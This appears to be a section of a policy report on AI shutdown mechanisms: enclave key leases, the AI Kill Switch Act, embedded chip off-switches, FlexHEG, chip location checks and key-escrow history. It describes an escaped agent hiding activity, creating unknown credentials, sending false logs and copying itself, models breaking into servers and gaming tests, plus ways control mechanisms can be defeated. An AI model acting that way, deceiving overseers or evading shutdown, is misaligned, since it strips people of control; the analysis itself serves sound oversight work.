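Tamper resistance makes this kind of halt more reliable. A developer that hands over unprotected weights cannot technically stop the recipient from using them, whereas a lease works as long as the enclave is secure. Someone who extracted the weights with an attack like TEE.fail would also escape the off-switch. The Future of Life Institute noted that the prototype was not ready for real use, partly because some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures and because it ran on Intel's ordinary processors, which are slow for large models. The demonstration used a small medical model called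 COVIDNet.

Because the prototype asks permission before every request, it can halt almost at once, but any fault in the custodian's server also stops the model. A commercial developer would probably choose a longer lease. Suppose the insurer's model decides 10,000 claims a day at a steady rate, and its enclave asks for a new lease only when the old one runs out:

| | 24-hour lease | Five-minute lease |
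|---|---|---|
| Renewals per day | 1 | 288 |
| Longest time to halt | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Average time to halt | 12 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Most claims decided after the order to stop | 10,000 | About 35 |
| Licence server fails for 1 hour | 1 in 24 chance that the model stops, for at most an hour | Model stops for 55 to 60 minutes |
| Licence server fails for 30 hours | Model stops for 6 to 30 hours | Model stops for almost 30 hours |

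Renewing early makes the service more reliable but slower to halt. With a 24-hour lease that the enclave renews every hour, the model would keep running through any licence server failure of up to 23 hours, but would take 23 to 24 hours to stop. Backup licence servers are better because they make failures rarer without lengthening the lease. But they give the developer more servers to defend, since an intruder who controlled any one of them could keep renewing a lease after an order to stop.

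The right lease length depends on whether it would do more harm to leave the model running when it should be stopped or to stop it when it should be running. A short lease makes sense for the insurer, because its staff can handle claims for an hour and a family may lose its home if a claim is wrongly rejected. A hospital that relied on a model to prioritise emergency patients might prefer a long lease and a telephone number for the host.

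A time-based lease also needs a clock that the host cannot slow down. Otherwise, the host could stretch a five-minute lease to a week. The prototype avoids this problem by counting requests instead, but a regulator would then not know exactly when the model would stop.

Whoever runs the licence server gains considerable power over the model's users. The developer could threaten to cut off the insurer in a dispute over prices, much as Anderson feared software vendors would. The Future of Life Institute suggested that a country like the United States could lease advanced models to its allies this way. An ally that depended on such a model would be giving a foreign company, and perhaps a foreign government, the power to switch it off. Later sections discuss building similar permissions into the chips and giving overseers a share of the keys.

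### Finding the person who can act

In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a way of stopping a system, who may not be the developer. They advise officials to establish where an incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention, and how to confirm that it worked. For example, if an insurer's model is rejecting valid claims from one town, the least disruptive intervention is to send that town's claims to human staff. The insurer owns that intervention and can carry it out without anyone else's key.

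A misbehaving agent could be much harder to stop. In a Brown University paper, Colgan and colleagues imagine such an agent under arrangements similar to those in the insurance example. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates credentials that nobody has a full list of, and sends the firm false logs.

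They set out six steps that people could take, from the most precise to the bluntest. The last column below adds what an enclave would change:

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail | Effect of an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deploying company | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | The host cannot look inside, so detection depends on the approved software |
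| Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about | Nobody can read a list of sealed credentials |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control | A key lease can reach copies in enclaves |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | None |
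| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable | None |
| Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad | None |

Protection therefore matters most in the first three steps. It makes the problem harder to notice and the agent's accounts harder to find, but it may give the developer an off switch that an ordinary licence would not. From the data centre step onward, the obstacles are legal and physical.

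Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI quickly. Officials would first have to find the right building. On-site backup power might then keep the machines running, as it did in two recent cases when data centres lost their connection to the grid. If the companies would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be a court order, which takes time. Cutting the power would also stop everything else that depended on the same supply.

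Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these failures as independent accidents, because a capable AI could try to cause several at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or taking over the computers that would carry it out. They also limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself faster than officials can issue an order.

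Developers are trying to speed up the early steps. Axios reports that OpenAI rebuilt its response system after its models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would remove the wait for a human decision, but a false alarm could then halt a service before anyone had checked it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

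Several American politicians want to make such capabilities compulsory. In July 2026, California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to be able to disable or slow down their systems. Despite its name, it would not involve a physical switch, according to DW.

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

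- It operates such a system, or one that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to others through a hosted service or similar means.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

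A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that posed a risk. The Secretary would have to consider a graduated approach, which might include slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

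The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

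A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify operators and users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

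The bill does not say who must hold the keys to a protected model. If the developer kept them all, nobody else could restart the model for an investigation, or block a restart if an intruder had taken over the developer's systems.

The duty to preserve the weights also conflicts with destroying a model's decryption key, one of the fastest ways to stop the model for good. The bill does not address whether keeping an unreadable file would count as preserving the weights. Letting a lease expire fits the duty better, because it stops the model and leaves the key intact.

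Preserving telemetry may be difficult too. In the insurance example, the developer never sees the claims, so the most useful records belong to the insurer. The insurer is probably not covered, because it uses the model for its own business rather than selling access to it. A developer that cannot read its customers' traffic would also struggle to suspend a "use pattern", unless the software inside the enclave could recognise it.

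The bill might also not cover the agent that Colgan and colleagues imagine. The mid-sized firm that runs it may earn too little to be covered. The developer may earn enough, but it has licensed the model without keeping any control over it. If the bill applied to that developer, a key lease would be one of the few ways to comply, so the bill would push developers towards stronger protection of licensed models.

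An auditor could confirm that one server is off, but could not easily confirm that every copy of the system has stopped. The key server's log and a licence server that had stopped granting renewals would both help, but neither would reveal a stolen copy.

### California's plans and a federal order

California has put more emphasis on testing the switch in advance. The State of California's Executive Order N-9-26 also asked officials to assess whether the state could require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and have an independent verification organisation regularly check that it worked. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations that followed on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate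 shutdown in an emergency. These are proposed changes to state law, and California does not yet have these powers.

Regular checks would address a weakness in the federal bill, which requires verification only after a company has carried out an emergency order. Without them, a company might discover only during the emergency that a forgotten copy did not respond, or that the employee with the necessary password was on holiday.

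On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The secrecy of the models' weights was not an obstacle, because the order went to the company that controlled them. The episode is good evidence that a government can halt a closed model when its developer is identifiable and obeys, but not that it can halt a model that has escaped or whose developer refuses.

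### Objections to a government shutdown power

Critics dispute who should have the power to shut down an AI system and when they should use it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who triggers a kill switch, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide on a response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the response would have to be proportionate. But the Act's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. Models often pursue unintended goals in small ways, such as making a test pass without fixing the program it was meant to check. Read literally, the definition could cover such behaviour whenever it happened outside structured testing, and only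 the proportionality requirement would then limit the response.

A government could also misuse the power against a company it disliked. The bill has some safeguards. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, and a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider or 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. However, asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the request fails if the department does not answer within five days. A company could lose much of its business before a judge heard the case. Having orders expire after a few days unless a court renewed them would reduce this risk and still allow a fast response.

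The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bill on cybersecurity grounds. A switch that can stop a widely used model is an attractive target. If hospitals and power companies depended on the model, an enemy could disrupt all of them by triggering the switch.

This objection has less force against the bill as written, which would have the government send orders to companies rather than give officials a shutdown mechanism of their own. AI companies can already close accounts and turn off their own services, so intruders already have a target. The risk grows if companies respond by automating shutdown or adopting very short leases, because an intruder could then cut off many customers at once by disabling a few servers. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and moving essential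 services to an earlier model could limit the damage.

Others worry that such laws would slow innovation. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* replies that companies could still develop useful products but would be accountable to the people who use them. The $500 million threshold supports this reply, since it exempts small companies. But the larger companies' customers would need a plan for losing the model without notice.

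Colgan and colleagues make the more practical criticism that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. The federal bill requires covered companies to have the technical means to stop a system, but it places no duties on data-centre hosts or electricity companies that are not covered themselves. Regular drills would expose such gaps before an emergency. In the insurance example, an inspector could have the developer withhold a lease renewal on a quiet evening and time how long the model kept answering.

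## Off-switches built into chips

Some researchers want to build an off-switch into the chip itself, which would stop the hardware whatever model it was running. They want this because other ways of stopping a model can fail. A court order works only if somebody obeys it, and cutting the power requires knowing which building the chips are in, so neither works on smuggled chips in an unknown place. A key lease fails once someone has extracted the weights.

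Such a switch has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. If a smuggler could remove it with a software update, it would restrain only people who already obeyed the rules. Tamper resistance usually makes oversight harder, but here the overseer depends on it. An owner override like the one Schoen proposed for PCs would make the switch useless.

### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as part of its addition circuitry or a junction that routes data left or right. The process would go like this:

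1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and withholds its function.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip sends its nonces to an authoriser, probably through the owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each nonce.
4. Each block checks the signature against the matching public key, which is part of the circuit, and adds a set amount to its allowance.
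5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero the block stops working until another licence arrives.

The chip is therefore off by default. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. An owner who cuts the connection to the authoriser only makes the chip stop sooner.

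The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Like the key-lease prototype, the design counts use instead of time, so it needs no trustworthy clock. An owner could make an allowance last for months by running the chip slowly, but would get no extra computing.

Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need to find only one way in. Petrie's design reverses this by requiring an attacker to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. An attacker could try to rewire the circuits with a focused ion beam, but this would take thousands of precise edits per chip, and the features of the most advanced chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve. An attacker could also try to disturb the voltage just as a circuit checks a licence, so that it skips the check. The blocks could make their checks at random times so that no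 single disturbance affected them all.

The main version of the block also holds only a public key, which cannot be used to sign licences, so an attack like TEE.fail would have no secret to extract.

Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a few in a laboratory would not matter much. Petrie assumes the main adversary is a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats a state with its own chip factories as a harder, more ambitious case.

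### What nobody has built yet

The design exists only on paper. Petrie estimates its size from published circuits but reports neither a simulation nor a test chip. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, nearly all for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% as many transistors as the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

The estimate suggests that the overhead would be small, but it does not show that the switch would work. Unless every route through the chip passed through several blocks, a programmer could write software that used only the unguarded routes. Petrie suggests auditing the chip's layout to rule this out. The blocks could also complicate the chip's physical design, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate users from using the chip.

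Thousands of copies of one circuit would also share the same flaws, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs. In one, which uses no cryptography, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply the 50 bits that the nonce specifies. After about 100 licences, or five years of use, an owner would have seen up to half of the bits. Petrie calculates that guessing the rest of a licence would then take about a year at one guess per second. That seems optimistic, because an owner who could request fresh nonces could keep doing so until one specified mostly bits already revealed.

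Petrie had earlier proposed a version that handles licensing in firmware, using security hardware that chips already have. This version would be quicker to introduce, but a sophisticated physical attack on one part of that hardware might defeat it.

Either version would leave out most chips already in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had a switch, chips without one would still supply half the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. That eighth could still run a great many copies of a dangerous model.

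### Rules that can change after the sale

A security block only counts permissions, so it works the same way whether a chip is running an insurance model or a weapons program. To stop the insurer's model, the authoriser would have to stop every chip that might run it, including those doing other customers' work. A cooperative data-centre host could stop the model faster by ending one enclave. The off-switch is useful when the host refuses or when nobody knows where the chips are.

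Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie proposed in 2025 with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, would be more selective. A tamper-resistant enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would check the chip's work against a set of rules and block anything that broke them. According to Gomes, FlexHEG could keep an attested log of training runs and limit the computing power available to work without an attestation. A rule could also list the models a chip may run. If an audit found that the insurer's model was biased, whoever controlled the rules could remove that model from the list without affecting the host's other customers.

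The rules would arrive as signed updates, so control of the system depends on whose signatures the second processor accepts. If the manufacturer's signature is enough, the government of the manufacturer's country can dictate the rules. If every update needs the owner's consent, the owner can reject any new restriction. Petrie points to arrangements in which several independent parties must agree, possibly including domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement. Gomes argues for an international institution with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

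FlexHEG is riskier for a chip's owner than a simple off-switch because an update could make the unit enforce rules that nobody had mentioned when the owner bought it. A security block can stop the chip but cannot impose new rules on it. Designers could reduce this risk by building permanent limits into the hardware, such as one that prevents any update from making the unit send out a customer's data.

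Gomes sees hardware like this as an alternative to restricting open-weight models. People could download the models freely, and the chips would enforce the safeguards. However, fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with so little computing power that a limit on computing power would not stop it. Gomes also notes that some capable models now run on ordinary consumer hardware, which might never contain such a unit.

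Most of the methods in Ansari's survey use existing commercial technology, but none would stop a determined state. By contrast, embedded off-switches and FlexHEG are meant for owners who may cheat, but they need new hardware and cooperation from the companies that design AI chips. FlexHEG also depends on its enclosure, and it is uncertain how well such enclosures would work on AI chips. Petrie's blocks don't depend on an enclosure because they are inside the chip's own circuits.

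### If someone steals or destroys the key

In Petrie's design, a thief with the authoriser's signing key could license any number of chips for as long as the chips lasted, but could not use the key to switch them off. Someone who wanted to disable the chips would have to destroy the key or keep the authoriser from using it.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the chips | Petrie's precautions | Remaining problem |
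|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can license any chip that accepts it | Several parties must sign; different batches of chips use different keys | Chips already sold cannot switch to a new key, because the old one is part of the circuit |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | The chips stop permanently | Encrypted backups in several places | Each backup is another target for thieves |
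| The connection to the authoriser fails | The chips stop when their allowance runs out | Licences that last for days; delivery by satellite or on storage devices | Longer licences make a deliberate halt slower |

A power failure would cancel even a licence that lasts for days, because a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it restarts. Every chip in the data centre would then need a new licence before it could work again. If the failure had also cut the connection to the authoriser, the chips would stay unusable after the power returned. A hospital that relied on the data centre would need a backup somewhere else.

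Requiring several parties to sign each licence would make theft harder. But because the chips stop by default, a few of those parties could also shut down all the chips by refusing to sign.

### Location checks are a different power

Most of the political argument has been about location checks, a much weaker measure that shows roughly where a chip is but does not stop it. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within a millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer. However, someone who extracted the chip's signing key could send replies from an approved building while the chip worked elsewhere.

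Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from southern Malaysia.

NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the aim is to combat smuggling. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA gave no start date.

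The main proposals differ in whether they can stop a chip and in how close they are to use:

| Measure | What it does | Can it stop a chip? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Tracks processors for audits | Not its stated purpose | Available; NVIDIA plans to require it of some customers |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to find out whether someone has diverted a chip | Does not require this | Close to a vote, as part of a larger bill |
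| Firmware licensing | Stops the chip when its licence runs out | Yes | Proposal for existing security hardware |
| Embedded security blocks | The same, with thousands of separate locks | Yes | Paper design for future chips |
| FlexHEG | Enforces rules that can change | Yes, if the rules provide for it | Proposal for future hardware |

A location check can lead to a shutdown if the chip also needs a licence to run. If the check showed that the chip had moved to a forbidden country, the authoriser could stop renewing its licence. A government that had only the location check would have to send inspectors or ask the local authorities for help.

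### China's questions and NVIDIA's answer

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip it sold to Chinese customers. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. According to the notice, American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The claim about shutdown went well beyond the lawmakers' proposal, which was about location, and the notice offered no evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

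NVIDIA told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no back doors and gave nobody remote access or control. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator had asked NVIDIA for supporting documents. The summons was not itself a penalty, but Geopolitechs warned that it could lead to a formal security review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese companies then had to stop buying from it.

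NVIDIA published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August. The company called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and argued that they create a single point of failure. It compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The chip gave officials a way to read the messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it. NVIDIA did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because these are optional and the user controls them.

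The argument about a single point of failure has some force against Petrie's proposal. The locks are spread across each chip, but the chips all depend on an authoriser, so an enemy who disabled the authoriser for long enough would disable the chips too. The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker, since an off-switch does not need to read anyone's data. But the nonces do leave the building, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about what else could leave with them. Petrie estimates that the nonces amount to about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks would produce about 160 kilobytes, because each nonce is 16 bytes long.

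The parking-brake comparison raises the more important objection, about who controls the switch. NVIDIA itself now offers Sentry, which Gulf News called a hardware kill switch for AI agents. Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary, according to Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. If the customer controls Sentry, the product is consistent with NVIDIA's position in 2025, but it would not help against a customer who wanted the agent to keep running.

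The Fleet Intelligence rule is less consistent with that position. In 2025 NVIDIA defended optional software, but it now intends to require some customers to use tracking software.

### What supporters say

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have mostly defended tracking, and their best evidence is the smuggling that already happens. Gomes cites a network that the US Department of Justice broke up. Between October 2024 and May 2025, it used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing NVIDIA's chips were reaching China illegally, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules.

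Supporters also reply that tracking is practical. NVIDIA privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs the Act, that the Act's tracking requirements were technically achievable, even while the industry was opposing it, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in November. If the account is accurate, it undermines the claim that tracking is impractical, but it does not address NVIDIA's objections to a kill switch.

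Petrie's paper partly defends an actual off-switch. Inspectors could audit the design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits to check for hidden additions. Both American and foreign governments could do this. A foreign government might then be satisfied that the switch did nothing except stop the chip, but it would still have to trust whoever issued the licences.

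### Would anyone abroad buy them?

China probably would not. Ten days before the regulator summoned NVIDIA, the Ministry of State Security had warned about back doors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. An actual off-switch would make such warnings much more credible. If Chinese buyers turned to Huawei instead, the United States would lose sales and have no switch in the chips those buyers used.

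This objection matters less if the United States stops selling its best chips to China anyway. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The relevant reaction would be that of buyers in countries the United States still wants to supply.

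Many of those countries have few alternatives. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. A hospital or bank in such a country might accept a licensed chip because it could not get another kind, and a foreign authoriser could then shut the chip down. Gomes worries that restrictions on AI deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign infrastructure, and a foreign off-switch could increase that dependence.

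Governments might use the switch for purposes its designers did not intend. In 2003, Anderson warned of a presidential button that could turn off every PC in China. This was an exaggeration at the time, but it would be a fair description of a licensing system for AI chips that one government controlled. A threat to withhold licences could be useful in a trade dispute even if nobody carried it out. Sellers could offer some protection by publishing the grounds for refusing a licence and giving notice before any refusal, except in emergencies. These promises would be more credible if buyers' governments were among the authorisers.

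### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, within a year of the law's enactment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. It can be in software, firmware or hardware, or it can be physical, and it need not include an off-switch. Location checks would qualify, and so would periodic inspections of the place where the chips are supposed to be.

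In July, congressional leaders moved to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The plan also met opposition in the United States, where Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to keep the defence bill free of additions that would harm the AI chip industry.

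According to Faisal, the other two bills would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

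Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was Scott's first public sign of support. By 4 December, congressional leaders had therefore agreed to include all three bills, but they had not released the text of the defence bill, and Congress had not passed it. The agreement could still fail. In 2025 NVIDIA, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence package.

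If the Chip Security Act passes, its effect will depend on what the Commerce Department chooses to require. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, and an owner who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. Location checks on individual chips would make this harder, because each chip's location would also be checked between inspections.

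## Keys held for overseers

A chip licence gives somebody outside the company a key that can stop hardware. Overseers could also hold keys to the protected model itself, so that an audit or shutdown would not depend on the developer's cooperation. Security researchers call this exceptional access, a deliberate way for an authorised third party to get past a protection that keeps everyone else out. In key escrow, the best-known form, someone other than the user stores a copy of the decryption key and releases it when the law allows.

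Governments have sought exceptional access to phones and messages since the early 1990s, and many security researchers have opposed it. Some of their objections also apply to AI models, but others depend on features specific to phones and messages.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American phone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls too strongly for any wiretap to decode. The US government worried that criminals would use it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the government persuaded AT&T to use the new chip, partly by promising to buy many of the devices itself, and announced the scheme in April 1993. Other manufacturers had a reason to adopt the chip because products containing it could be exported freely, while the law treated other encryption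 as a weapon and restricted its export.

A wiretap on a Clipper call would have worked like this:

1. The two devices agree on a session key, which they use for that call only.
2. The caller's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its own unit key, which the government also holds.
3. The chip puts the result in a 128-bit block, together with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting errors). It encrypts the block with a "family key" that all the chips share, and sends it.
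4. The receiving chip checks the block and refuses to decrypt the call if the check fails.
5. An investigator who has recorded the call opens the block with the family key and reads the serial number.
6. Two escrow agencies each hand over their share of that chip's unit key. The investigator combines the shares, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in step 4. The receiving chip did not have the caller's unit key, so it could not check whether the block contained the session key. It could only test the block's 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A caller could therefore try random blocks on their own chip until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts. The call would go through with full encryption, but an investigator who opened the block would find nothing useful.

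The chip was tamper-resistant, but Blaze didn't have to open it. He used only its normal interface, on a sample the NSA had given him. *The New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page in 1994, and by 1996 the chip was defunct. Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway, because the key database was an attractive target and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free.

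NVIDIA cited the Clipper chip as a warning that built-in access helps hackers. The flaw Blaze found let users keep the government out while appearing to comply, rather than letting outsiders listen to calls. An AI developer could similarly appear to comply by depositing a key that does not open the model it is running. A regulator should therefore test the key well before it is needed. An inspector could use it to decrypt the current weights file inside an enclave, then check that the hash of the weights matches that of the model serving customers.

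### The argument of *Keys under doormats*

When American and British leaders asked for exceptional access again in 2014 and 2015, fifteen computer scientists and security experts replied. They included Blaze and Ross Anderson, the critic of trusted computing. The argument that Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, put forward runs roughly as follows:

1. Exceptional access would reverse good security practice. Many services now create a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, which is called forward secrecy. Someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. An escrow key that opens old messages would remove this protection.
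2. It would make systems more complex, and complex systems have more flaws. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test the feature. Because police would use it secretly, testing would also be harder.
3. It would create concentrated targets. Whoever stole the police's keys could read everything the police could. Since police want access quickly, the holders could not keep the keys offline or split them up, as engineers normally would with anything so valuable.
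4. Other countries would demand the same access. Somebody would have to decide which governments qualified, and companies might have to satisfy several that disagreed.
5. A legal requirement for exceptional access would therefore do serious damage, and legislators should reject any proposal that does not deal with these problems in detail.

The best evidence for this argument comes from telephone networks, where the law already required a way in for the police. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the wiretapping feature of a Vodafone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The feature had arrived with an upgrade. Vodafone Greece had never bought it and lacked the auditing tools that went with it. The spying was discovered only because some text messages did not reach their recipients. In Italy, insiders at the main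 telephone company appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. When the NSA tested switches built to meet wiretap rules, it found security problems in every one.

### The intrusion disclosed in 2024

A 1994 US law, CALEA, requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that a Chinese hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone networks. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered police requests. The hackers had also stolen call records and some private communications, mostly of people in government or politics.

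Opponents of exceptional access soon cited the case. Preneel's *The ongoing crypto wars* lists it alongside the Greek affair as an example of abuse. The case supports the premise about concentrated targets, because the hackers looked for the wiretap systems once they were inside. But it is weaker evidence that they got in through those systems. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official described the wiretap systems as one of several targets and not always the point of entry. At two of the companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network first.

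The networks were also badly protected in general. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report for CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Without CALEA, the hackers would probably still have got in, but they would have had less to find.

An early 2026 breach of a network that the FBI itself uses to manage wiretaps is better evidence about the people who hold the keys. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of the people being surveilled. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* calls the breach China-linked. An AI regulator with a smaller budget than the FBI's should not assume that it could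 guard a key better.

### Replies from supporters of lawful access

The US attorney general William Barr gave one of the strongest replies in a 2019 speech, which *Attorney General Barr and Encryption* (Schneier, 2019) quotes at length. Barr argued that no product is perfectly secure, so the question is how much risk exceptional access adds. If a phone could either resist 99.5% of threats and give the police no access, or resist 99% and give them 80% of the access they want, he thought society should clearly choose the second. He added that these were consumer products, not "nuclear launch codes". Barr had been a telephone company's chief lawyer when CALEA came in, and said that the system had by and large worked.

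Bruce Schneier, a security expert who co-wrote *Keys under doormats*, welcomed the admission that access weakens security, but pointed out that legislators and nuclear plant operators use the same phones as everyone else. Barr's percentages, which were only an illustration, also understate the loss, because a drop in protection from 99.5% to 99% doubles the share of threats that succeed.

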